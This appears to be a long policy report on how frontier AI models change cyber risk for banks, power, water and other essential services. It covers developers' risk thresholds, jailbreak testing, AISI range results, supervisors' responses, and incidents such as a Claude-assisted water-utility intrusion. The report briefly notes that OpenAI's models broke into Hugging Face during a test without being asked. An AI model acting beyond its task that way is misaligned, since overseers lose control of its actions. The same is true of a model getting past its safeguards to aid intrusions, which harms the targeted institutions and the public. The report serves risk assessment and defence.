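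OpenAI's external testing of GPT-6 Astra may not fully reflect the change. Testers from four private organisations first checked how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak allowed, then whether the jailbroken model could still write exploits. They found no jailbreak that met the criteria. If the first check mainly favours jailbreaks that allow many kinds of prohibited behaviour, it could screen out one that allows only a single, very dangerous kind. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added safeguards against them.

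### Where companies draw the line

Companies use threat models to set thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Three leading developers differ on thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI has two, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no entry for cyberattacks.

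| Company | Published | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | July 2026 | The model removes obstacles to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | September 2026 | The model develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
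| Google | April 2026 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | None in its table |

Testers can check OpenAI's thresholds fairly directly because they describe what a model can do. Google's threshold is based on the harm that would follow, which is closer to what people care about but much harder to measure. Google compares that harm with a world without generative AI, so the threshold itself doesn't change when competitors release better models.

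Google does take competitors' models into account when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk from its own model likely to be low. The same baseline reasoning applies to a jailbreak. That reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every company followed it, the least careful one would effectively set the standard for all of them.

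Anthropic raises a similar concern, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report justifying it.

Anthropic's table covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed an Anthropic cyber threshold for models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. Anthropic's current policy focuses on catastrophes such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A theft of several billion dollars, one of OpenAI's three scenarios, might not qualify.

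The missing entry makes it harder for outsiders to predict which capabilities would lead Anthropic to add more cyber classifiers. Anthropic does still guard against cyber misuse, and launched Fable 5 with unusually strict cyber classifiers.

Crossing a threshold can delay a model's release and lead to tighter security. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted its early use inside the company. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached its cyber threshold. It recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google thinks the benefits of even stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation, because automated defences could limit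 the damage from a theft.

### Why thresholds are hard to set

The Frontier Model Forum describes four ways to set a threshold:

- **Computing power** used in training is the easiest to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more risk.
- **Capability** is a better guide to danger, though it is hard to test well. Most companies use this approach.
- **Outcomes** tie a threshold to a specific disaster, but a company may struggle to define a realistic set of scenarios and test for them.
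- **Risk** puts a number on the likelihood or severity of harm. It measures the danger most directly, but nobody can estimate it reliably.

According to the Forum, companies' cyber thresholds mostly concern models that significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out complete attacks by themselves. Companies haven't agreed on how much help is "significant" or what counts as a well-protected target. This disagreement matters in practice, as OpenAI's and Irregular's conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra on well-protected targets showed.

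The Forum also leaves open how to count small gains spread across many attackers. If a model helped thousands of novices attack small organisations, the combined damage could be national in scale even if the model enabled none of OpenAI's three scenarios. OpenAI also designs its safeguards to prevent this kind of harm, in which moderately skilled people attack large numbers of poorly protected targets.

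### Putting numbers on the risk

A basic quantitative model estimates the expected annual loss by multiplying the number of capable groups, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a success. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups each make two attempts a year, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $5 billion in damage. The expected loss is then $2 billion a year.

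That figure looks more precise than it is. Suppose each of the four inputs could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the result could easily be off by a factor of nine, giving a range from about $220 million to $18 billion. If all four errors pushed the result in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 81. The figure is also an average over many years, most of which would have no successful attack and a few of which would have a disastrous one.

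The model is more useful for comparing situations. If a jailbreak increased the number of capable groups from 20 to 30 and doubled their chance of success, the expected loss would triple, whether a successful attack cost $1 billion or $50 billion. A developer could compare two jailbreaks in the same way, or compare fixing a jailbreak today with fixing it next month.

Someone still has to estimate how much the jailbreak changes those inputs. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how a model's test results translate into real-world risk. Controlled trials with people could help, especially if they compared the same model with and without its safeguards. Until someone runs them, it is more honest to give a range based on stated assumptions than a single dollar figure.

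### A severe jailbreak and a severe incident

These estimates and the CJS scale for rating jailbreaks both concern harm that might happen. Governments also rate cyber incidents that have already begun. In 2018, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre introduced a six-category scale. The lowest category includes attacks on individuals. The highest, a national cyber emergency, involves sustained disruption of essential services or damage to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life.

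An attack's category on the UK scale depends on its effects and who suffers them, not on whether the attacker used AI, so an attacker with a stolen password and no AI could cause a national emergency. A CJS-4 jailbreak might cause no incident if the developer fixed it before anyone used it.

The incident category helps a government decide how many people to send and which agencies to involve, while the jailbreak rating helps a developer decide how quickly to change its safeguards, ideally before an incident occurs.

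A serious attack can involve a jailbreak that was not itself severe. In the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, for example, a skilled intruder could probably have entered many of the same systems without AI. To rate the jailbreak, investigators would have to work out how much of the attack would have failed without it.

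## How exposed is the financial system, and what have supervisors done?

Most cyberattacks on banks have harmed only one bank. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, doesn't expect this to last. According to its paper *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the system has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom happening at the same time. Cheap, automated attacks could succeed more often and coincide more often.

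Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), are mainly worried about familiar attacks reaching many firms at once, rather than AI inventing new kinds of attack.

### How trouble spreads from one firm to others

Banks use many of the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source components, so one flaw can expose many banks at once. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, there will be one a year on average, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is below one in a million. Now suppose instead that attackers can get in only through a flaw in a component all 100 banks use, and that there is a 1% chance each year that they exploit it everywhere. The average is still one breach a year, but attackers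 get into every bank in about one year in 100 and into none in the other years.

Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so a bank that studies only its own systems can't tell which case it is in.

Adrian and colleagues distinguish between sharing software and sharing a provider. Banks that use the same software each have their own copy and can usually install a fix, but an attack on a shared cloud provider can interrupt all of them, and they have to wait for the provider to recover. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, includes a register of financial firms' technology suppliers. The ESRB warns that the register may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and open-source components, and that some firms don't have to keep one.

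Payments connect banks even when they share no technology. Banks rely on the payments they receive during the day to fund the ones they have to make. Suppose a large bank owes other banks $10 billion today and they owe it the same amount. If attackers stop it from sending payments but not from receiving them, up to $10 billion builds up in its account and the other banks are short by that much. They may have to borrow or delay their own payments, even though only one bank was breached and no money was stolen. The central bank can lend them cash to get through the day, provided its own systems still work.

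Clearing houses and settlement systems work out what traders owe each other and complete the transfers. The ESRB considers them particularly vulnerable because they are harder to replace than any single bank. An intrusion into international banking systems is one of the three catastrophes OpenAI uses to plan its safeguards.

Loss of confidence after a breach could do more damage than the breach itself. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* describes a scenario from the UK's National Risk Register in which attackers target financial infrastructure and overwrite the data on hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years. People who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money in large numbers, and a bank can't repay everyone at once because it lends out much of what its customers deposit.

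A bank facing withdrawals would normally try to calm its customers by showing that its finances are sound, but that is difficult when its records are in doubt. Other banks couldn't easily check its finances either, so they might not lend to it, and a bank with good loans could run out of money.

The damage would also depend on the state of the markets. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks, already considers them fragile. In August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about weaknesses in government debt and private credit and about stretched asset prices, according to the FSB's summary (2026). Investors are also using more borrowed money in bond and equity markets, according to the accompanying press release (FSB, 2026). Investors who have borrowed heavily may have to sell quickly when prices fall,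 so a cyberattack that would be harmless in a calm year could start a much larger fall.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage of July 19, 2024 shows how widely a failure at one supplier can spread. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, which crashed and couldn't restart normally. Microsoft estimated that this happened to about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Banks, airlines and hospitals were among those affected, because CrowdStrike's software was used mainly by large organisations. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

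CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which contained the outage. Computers that were off or disconnected during that time were unaffected, as were those not running Windows. But withdrawing the update didn't repair machines that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again.

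The CrowdStrike outage was unusually easy to contain because the company knew exactly what it had sent, the same repair worked on most machines, and nobody was trying to undo the repair. Attackers who got control of a widely used update could hide what they had changed, or delete data instead of crashing computers. The outage didn't cause a bank run, probably because people quickly learned the cause and had no reason to think their money was gone.

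In his letter, Bailey asks firms to prepare for something worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his call for firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them. A bank that can do this can recover without relying on any machine the attackers may have accessed.

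Central payment systems have failed too. Adrian and colleagues mention the February 2025 outage of TARGET, which settles payments between banks in the euro area, and a 2023 technical problem with the Bank of England's equivalent. Both incidents show that problems in these systems can affect the core markets that depend on them, although neither was a cyberattack.

### The race to repair

Attackers can use a vulnerability until the victim fixes it, and many organisations are slow to do so. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon Business figures showing that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and 13% with stolen credentials such as passwords. This was the first time that exploited vulnerabilities had been the most common way in. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws listed by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, down from 38% the year before.

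Organisations could have repaired the same number of flaws in both years, and the share would still have fallen from 38% to 26% if the number needing repair rose by about 46%. The figures aren't specific to banks, which must meet stricter security rules than most companies. But they describe 2025, so slow repair was already a serious problem before Mythos Preview was released.

Aldasoro and colleagues counted the critical flaws in the US government's public vulnerability database. The count rose from about seven a day in 2018–2021 to ten a day in 2022–2025 and almost 20 a day after April 1, 2026. The latest figure covers only seven weeks, and the totals also grow because there is more software and more people are looking for flaws.

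A rise in published flaws can be a good sign, because software makers can fix only the flaws they know about. Firefox's monthly security fixes increased sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But a bank has to test and install every fix, and attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs, as tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed.

The bank's exposure depends on how quickly it can fix a flaw compared with how quickly attackers can exploit it. Suppose the bank needs 10 days to test and install a fix. If attackers need 14 days to build an exploit, the bank finishes first, but if they need only one, it is exposed for nine days. Even if the bank halved its time to five days, it would still be exposed for four.

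The ESRB calls this an "unpatchable" window and thinks that current models can turn a known flaw into a usable exploit in well under a day. During that window the bank needs other protection, such as disconnecting the affected system or limiting what an intruder could reach from it. Adrian and colleagues emphasise limiting the intruder's reach, which they call reducing a breach's "blast radius".

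Banks have good reasons for taking ten days. They have to keep payments running and test changes before installing them. Some fixes depend on an outside supplier or on open-source developers who can't keep up with reported flaws. A bank may also have old systems that were designed with little thought to security. Rushing is also risky, as CrowdStrike's customers found when a faulty security update crashed their computers.

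It isn't clear how much unusual software protects a bank. Adrian and colleagues warn that AI can search old or specialised programs written in languages that few human attackers know. They also suggest that AI is less effective against systems written for a single customer. Both could be true, but the second claim, made in June, now looks weaker because GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on SRE-Bench's privately developed software in September.

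Banks in poorer countries often rely on small suppliers for custom software, and those suppliers can be slow to fix it. These banks also use the same global cloud services and operating systems as banks elsewhere, but have less money for defence and less access to the best AI tools.

The evidence that attackers could move this fast is stronger than the evidence that they usually do. Crisanto and colleagues write that the time between discovery and exploitation has shrunk from weeks to minutes. Adrian and colleagues include a chart showing a sharp fall over several years in the average time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed exploitation. The chart counts only flaws that attackers exploited. If it groups them by year of publication, part of the fall is automatic, because a flaw published in 2026 can't yet have taken two years to exploit.

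At the end of August, The Record reported that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more fixes, but that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. That may be changing, since India's cybersecurity agency reported in November that attackers were using AI to quickly prepare exploits for known flaws, including by studying software updates.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, which is widely used in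 online finance. Banks don't need to panic, but the findings strengthen the case for starting to replace older cryptography, which can take a large organisation years.

### Unauthorised payments in India

On November 20, 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a critical advisory about attackers making unauthorised payments through companies' own systems. It covers financial firms, technology companies that support government-linked payments, and platforms that pay suppliers.

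In these incidents, attackers changed the business records or approval relationships that determine who gets paid. The company's payment system then worked normally and sent the money to the wrong place. Checking that each payment request was valid didn't help, because the false information was in the records behind the request. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover ordinary payment fraud, but they would cover breaking into a company's systems to change its records.

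News coverage made the role of AI in these payments sound more certain than it was. The headline of The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) combines CERT-In's report of unauthorised payments with its separate finding, from other investigations, that attackers were using AI agents to break into companies, government bodies and universities. The November 20 warning doesn't establish that the people who changed the payment records used AI.

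India's CERT-In did make that connection in earlier warnings. The Hacker News quotes its finding that in a financially motivated campaign, AI tools cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. Early in November, the agency also linked attacks on financial firms to a group it calls Crafty Falcon, which automated its intrusions with several hacking tools. One was CyberStrikeAI, the tool Microsoft later connected to an intrusion at an internet provider.

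India's cybercrime centre, I4C, reported that the attacks had led to unauthorised transactions worth multiple crore rupees (one crore is 10 million) at banks, other lenders and financial technology companies. It said the attackers got in through unpatched software or badly configured servers exposed to the internet.

IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers increasingly chose weekends and holidays. At those times, thefts that take hours rather than days are more likely to finish before staff return. Some attackers also came back to firms that had responded to earlier warnings without fully fixing their weaknesses.

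The Indian authorities have reported thefts, and the use of AI in at least some of the attacks on financial firms. They haven't given a total for the losses. "Crafty Falcon" is a label for a pattern of activity, not the name of a known person or organisation. It is unclear which models the tools used or whether anyone needed a jailbreak.

We also can't tell how many of the thefts would have failed without AI. The weaknesses were ordinary, but attackers who can finish in hours can exploit such weaknesses before a bank's next routine check. India's central bank had already warned commercial banks about AI-accelerated attacks on April 27, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026).

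The reports describe thefts from individual firms, not a failure that spread between them. The ESRB calls risk "systematic" when attackers hit many institutions independently, and "systemic" when the attacks together impair the financial system. Even on the worst reading, the Indian campaign was at most systematic.

### What supervisors did

Financial supervisors responded to the new models mainly by asking banks to take familiar measures faster. Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reviewed the response in 11 jurisdictions. Authorities generally tightened their existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep essential services running during a disruption). They didn't create separate rules for AI-enabled attacks.

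In the UK, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on May 15 telling firms to act on areas including vulnerability management, supplier risks, network protection and recovery from attacks. In June, an industry group co-chaired by the Bank of England issued voluntary guidance. The group expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes hours.

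The European Central Bank wrote to bank chief executives, asking them to keep their systems secure. It had also publicly urged banks to use the AI tools they already had to look for vulnerabilities, even minor ones. Minor flaws matter because a capable model can combine several of them into a serious attack. But searching for them also gives banks more to repair, and the European Systemic Risk Board worries that banks already have trouble deciding what to fix first.

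Hong Kong's monetary authority told banks in June to review their defences on the assumption that attacks would come at machine speed and scale. It set up a task force on AI-driven cyber risks so that banks, officials and outside experts could exchange information about threats, and it is developing a new test of how well banks recover. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, created a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take much less time than a full review and which it can use to respond to a recent incident.

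Some of the supervisors' additions concern the AI agents that banks themselves use. They include keeping an inventory of the agents and a log of their actions, limiting the systems they can reach, and requiring a person to approve important actions. Banks also need a reliable way to stop an agent. These measures would be useful even without jailbreaks, because models can attack systems without being asked to, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

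Supervisors made a reasonable choice in using the existing rules. They already had legal powers and staff who understood them, and a new regime could have taken years while the models changed every few months. The basic defences also haven't changed much. A bank still has to know what software it runs, patch it, limit what each account can do and keep backups that attackers can't reach.

However, the existing rules can slow repairs because, as the ESRB points out, they require banks to assess, test and approve changes before making them. Bailey warned that faster patching could cause new operational problems if testing and recovery don't adapt. A bank can't always meet supervisors' demands if they want repairs within hours and also treat every interruption as a failure. Crisanto and colleagues cite a proposal from the Institute of International Finance, an industry body, that supervisors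 accept more planned downtime as a sign of good security practice. That seems sensible as long as banks can't use it to excuse outages caused by poor preparation.

The rules also cover only some of the companies that matter. A supervisor can order a bank to review its suppliers, but the bank may have no real alternative to a large cloud provider. Australia's banking supervisor, APRA, also raised the risk that a foreign government could cut off access to an AI model that banks depend on. The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already cut off access to those models, and it was still in force for many users when APRA raised the risk on June 24.

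Crisanto and colleagues describe what supervisors asked for, but not how banks responded. The best evidence that the requests worked would be shorter repair times and faster recovery in realistic tests, and a letter to chief executives is not evidence of either.

### Systemic threat or ordinary risk?

The four international assessments from the summer of 2026 agree that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper. They differ in their confidence that attackers will gain an advantage over defenders, and in their main concern.

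| Assessment | Main concern | Who gains from AI? | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian and colleagues, IMF, June | Many firms hit at once through shared technology | Possibly attackers, though AI is also essential for defence | Limiting the damage from a breach and recovering from it |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, BIS, July | Attackers need only one way in, while firms invest too little in finding flaws | Depends on access, computing power and incentives; costs may favour attackers | Early access for defenders, and sharing what they find |
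| ESRB, July | Too little time to repair, and dependence on foreign AI companies | Attackers in the short to medium term, probably defenders later | Coordinated action across the EU |
| FSB chair's letter, August | A loss of confidence in markets that are already fragile | Both attackers and defenders | Recovery, reliable suppliers and safe release of models |

The ESRB takes the strongest position, describing a structural increase in systemic risk "for which no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists" and expecting attackers to have a decisive advantage for some time. Aldasoro and colleagues are more cautious about predicting the outcome, partly because defenders can use the same models. They also note that investors sold shares in several cybersecurity companies after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Greater cyber risk should increase demand for those companies' products,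 but investors may have thought that the new models made the products obsolete, or that banks could defend themselves with AI.

Views also differ on how much to rely on AI companies' safeguards. Bailey wants countries to close gaps in the rules for developing and releasing advanced models. Adrian and colleagues think authorities can't depend on keeping the models away from attackers, because the capabilities will spread. The two approaches are compatible, and the short lag of open-weight models behind the most advanced ones is a reason to do both. Careful release can give banks a few extra months, but that time helps only if banks use it to repair their systems.

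ESRB's scenarios are less alarming than its conclusions might suggest. In the mildest, criminals use AI to attack smaller financial firms and cryptocurrency companies. Authorities have to take over one failing bank, and some cryptocurrency companies go bankrupt, but the wider system keeps working. The scenarios show how a crisis could develop, but ESRB doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

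Crisanto and colleagues found that large financial institutions are divided too. Some see the new models as a potentially systemic threat, while others think their existing risk management can handle them. There is evidence for the second view. Attackers still depend heavily on weak logins and known flaws, both of which a bank can fix. AI also helps defenders work faster. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's models, it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

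Ordinary risk management is probably enough for thefts like those in India. A bank can patch its servers, independently check changes to payment records and set aside money for the remaining losses. No public evidence so far shows AI doing more damage to the financial system than such thefts. The argument for treating the threat as systemic is that financial firms share suppliers, and the CrowdStrike outage supports it better than any AI-assisted attack to date.

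A bank can manage its own weaknesses well and still have little reason to deal with shared ones. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that finding a flaw in common software may benefit the whole system far more than the firm that pays for the search. Suppose searching a component costs $1 million and would prevent an expected loss of $500,000 at each of the 50 banks that use it. A bank that paid the full cost itself would be $500,000 worse off, so it would have good reason to refuse. If the 50 banks split the cost, each would pay $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500,000.

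## How exposed are power, water and other essential services?

Power stations, waterworks and factories control physical equipment with computers called operational technology (OT), which read sensors, start pumps, open valves and switch circuits. An intruder who controls these computers could cut off a town's electricity or damage a machine that takes months to replace. Reaching OT is usually harder than getting into an office network, and keeping a service down for long is harder still.

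### How industrial systems differ from office computers

A pump controller may run for 20 or 30 years, sometimes on software that its maker no longer repairs, whereas companies replace their laptops every few years. A company can often install a security fix on its laptops overnight, but installing one on a controller can mean stopping the equipment, so many plants wait for their next planned shutdown.

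This makes faster exploit writing less important for a plant than for a bank. Suppose a plant installs fixes once a year and a flaw becomes public at a random point in that year. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the plant is exposed for about 154 days on average. If AI cuts this to one day, the average rises to about 181 days, but the plant was already exposed for most of the time before the fix. A bigger worry is that AI could find many more flaws in old equipment that few people have ever examined.

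Since plants can't patch quickly, they rely on other protections.

| Protection | What AI could weaken | What AI leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce specialist knowledge | A model can identify industrial equipment and read its manuals within minutes | Details of a particular plant that nobody has written down |
| Separation from the office network | A model can find overlooked connections faster | A link built so that data can physically travel only outwards |
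| Safety systems | A model could help attack those that run on software | Relief valves and other mechanical devices |
| Manual operation | Nothing directly | Staff who can reach the equipment and know how to run it |

Software-based safety systems deserve particular care. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, which led to the intrusion's discovery. The attackers had apparently made a mistake in their code, and an AI model that is good at testing code could help other attackers avoid a similar one.

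Some of these protections are weakening for reasons unrelated to AI. Bader, Wagner and Serror point out in *PowerRange* that power grids offer attackers more ways in as they become more digital and more dependent on communication networks. Similarly, a utility that connects its pumps to the internet so that an engineer can check them from home loses some of the protection of keeping them separate from outside networks.

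### How Ukraine got its power back in 2015

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the companies' networks before they took over the control systems and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations.

The companies restored power within about six hours. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which worked because the power lines and transformers were undamaged and the crews knew what to do. The attackers had disabled some of the remote-control equipment, so staff had to keep running substations manually long after power was restored.

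AI might have shortened the months of preparation, but it couldn't have made the breakers harder to close. It could matter more by helping attackers hit more places at once. If a company has 20 crews and each needs an hour per substation, they could restore 20 substations in an hour, but 200 would take ten hours. Manual operation also works only if a company keeps enough trained people, and a highly automated grid may not have them.

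Attackers can sometimes stop a physical service without touching the equipment that provides it. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline for several days after criminals locked its business computers with ransomware. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls. An AI model would need only skill with ordinary office networks to help with an attack like that.

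### AISI's "Cooling Tower" tests

AISI has one range, "Cooling Tower", that directly tests industrial attacks. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and AISI runs it with the models' safeguards off. The results so far are uneven.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 13 | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Not completed |
| April 30 | GPT-5.5 | Not completed |
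| May 13 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| June 9 | Mythos 5, early versions | Not completed; reached two of seven milestones |

The April failures reveal little about the models' ability to operate industrial controls, because neither model got that far. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range. GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps that come before the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

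AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that the newer, stronger version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete the range. Epoch AI identifies this version as the one Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing participants, so it was already in use outside Anthropic.

Mythos 5 then did worse, even though it matched Mythos Preview on AISI's corporate range. According to AISI's summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Mythos 5 completed two operational technology milestones but none of the other five. AISI drew no strong conclusion about the model's ability to attack industrial systems.

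That caution seems right. Suppose Mythos 5 also had ten attempts and the two models were equally good. If they succeeded three times in total, all three successes would come from the same model about a fifth of the time. Three successes in ten attempts is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the result shows that a model can complete this simulated attack without human help, but not how reliably.

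"Cooling Tower" also differs greatly from a real power station. Like AISI's other early ranges, it is small and has no active defenders, and the exercise ends when the model achieves its goal. In a real plant, the operators would then try to regain control, and mechanical safety devices could still prevent the worst damage.

Newer models may well do better on "Cooling Tower", since earlier models had trouble with its IT part and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved a hardened corporate network in the autumn. AISI has had less opportunity to test Anthropic's newer models before release. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, although AISI had been able to test Mythos 5.

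### The Monterrey water utility

The clearest real case of an attacker using AI against an industrial system was part of the campaign against Mexican government agencies. In January 2026, the attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. The industrial security company Dragos studied more than 350 files recovered from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

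The attacker had asked Claude to explore the office network and had shown no interest in industrial systems. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude found a server that linked the office network to the utility's industrial equipment. It identified the server as an important target, read the manufacturer's documentation and looked for a way in. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a summary from a water-sector security body, says that Claude recommended trying to guess the server's password and then tried it.

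None of the guesses worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems. Even a successful login wouldn't have shown that the attacker could interrupt the water supply. They would still have had to work out how the pumps and valves were connected, and the utility's staff might have been able to run them by hand.

Dragos concludes that current models offer no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but make those systems more visible to attackers who are already in the office network. Claude supplied knowledge the attacker apparently lacked, but an industrial specialist would have recognised the server too. Dragos thinks that mapping the network by hand, however, would have taken considerably longer.

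Tests of exploit writing can easily miss this kind of uplift. An intruder who came to steal data tried to enter a water system because the model identified it. Many intruders must have come across similar servers without recognizing them. If models routinely explain what such servers do, more thieves will have the option of causing physical disruption, although most would probably rather sell data than cut off a city's water.

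Dragos also argues that firewalls, passwords and patches will become less effective by themselves, so operators need to monitor their industrial networks for intruders as well. That is plausible, but Dragos sells such monitoring, and the Monterrey case only partly supports the argument, because a password that Claude couldn't guess was apparently enough to keep the attacker out.

As of spring 2026, Dragos had not seen AI autonomously compromise and disrupt infrastructure in any real investigation. The Monterrey attacker used models from February or earlier, so the case doesn't show what the same person could do with a model from this autumn.

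### The French supermarket attack

Around October 11, 2026, attackers remotely triggered the defrost function on refrigerators at hundreds of French supermarkets, and fresh food spoiled, according to Martin's *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (2026). Early reports listed about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores as affected. On October 13, Finance Minister Roland Lescure told Parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to AsiaOne's *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* (2026).

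This was a successful attack on operational technology, and unlike the Monterrey intrusion it caused physical losses. But reports from officials, retailers and journalists in the first days don't establish whether AI played any part. The French broadcaster BFMTV reported that the attackers had targeted older software on refrigeration controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. People have exploited outdated software for decades, so that detail doesn't point to AI or rule it out. The attack's speed and the number of stores affected don't settle the question either, because an ordinary script can send the same command to hundreds of machines.

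Counting the supermarket attack as AI misuse is therefore a guess, but the attack is still useful evidence about exposure. The attackers didn't need to break anything because they used a normal function of the equipment. Many stores used the same make of controller, so one weakness affected all of them, much as a flaw in shared software can affect many banks.

The damage was also limited. About 93% of French supermarkets were unaffected, and technicians could work on the refrigerators in each store. A similar attack on controllers that keep medicines cold, or on every large chain in the week before Christmas, would have been much harder to cope with.

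SANS Institute's *SEC536* mentions that pro-Russian hackers tried to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden in the spring of 2025. The attack failed, and no role for AI has been established. People were already trying to cause this kind of damage before the strongest hacking models existed.

### Hospitals and telecoms

Hospitals depend on ordinary office computers for patient records, appointments and test results. In May 2017, the self-spreading malware WannaCry disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Staff could switch to paper, but that is slower, and delayed test results can harm patients even when medical devices still work.

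There is confirmed AI involvement in attacks on healthcare, but the known harm is data theft and extortion rather than disrupted services. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them by threatening to publish the data. Publishing such data can do lasting harm to patients.

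Telecoms companies have fewer backup options, because nobody can route millions of calls by hand. In December 2023, attackers wiped much of the computer network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, some for days. The attack had no known connection to AI. In the AI-assisted intrusion that Microsoft investigated at an internet provider, the attackers reached subscriber records, but Microsoft didn't report an outage. A long outage would also disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies, which all use telecoms networks.

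### Large operators and small utilities

A large power company is a more attractive target than a small town's waterworks, but it can usually afford a security team that watches its networks at night. It may also have spare equipment and engineers who practise running the system manually. A small utility might have one person who looks after the computers and also does several other jobs.

In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran got into an internet-connected controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US officials thought such controllers probably still had their default passwords. An alarm went off and staff switched to manual operation. The water kept flowing because the utility was simple enough to run by hand. A large modern power grid is harder to break into, but it is too complex for a few people to operate without computers.

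AI seems likely to erode the protection that small utilities got from being unimportant targets. Anthropic reported that AISI judged in June that Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could attack small company networks with weak security once they had a foothold. Many small utilities have office networks like this. Attackers can now download a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they may not need a jailbreak to attack them.

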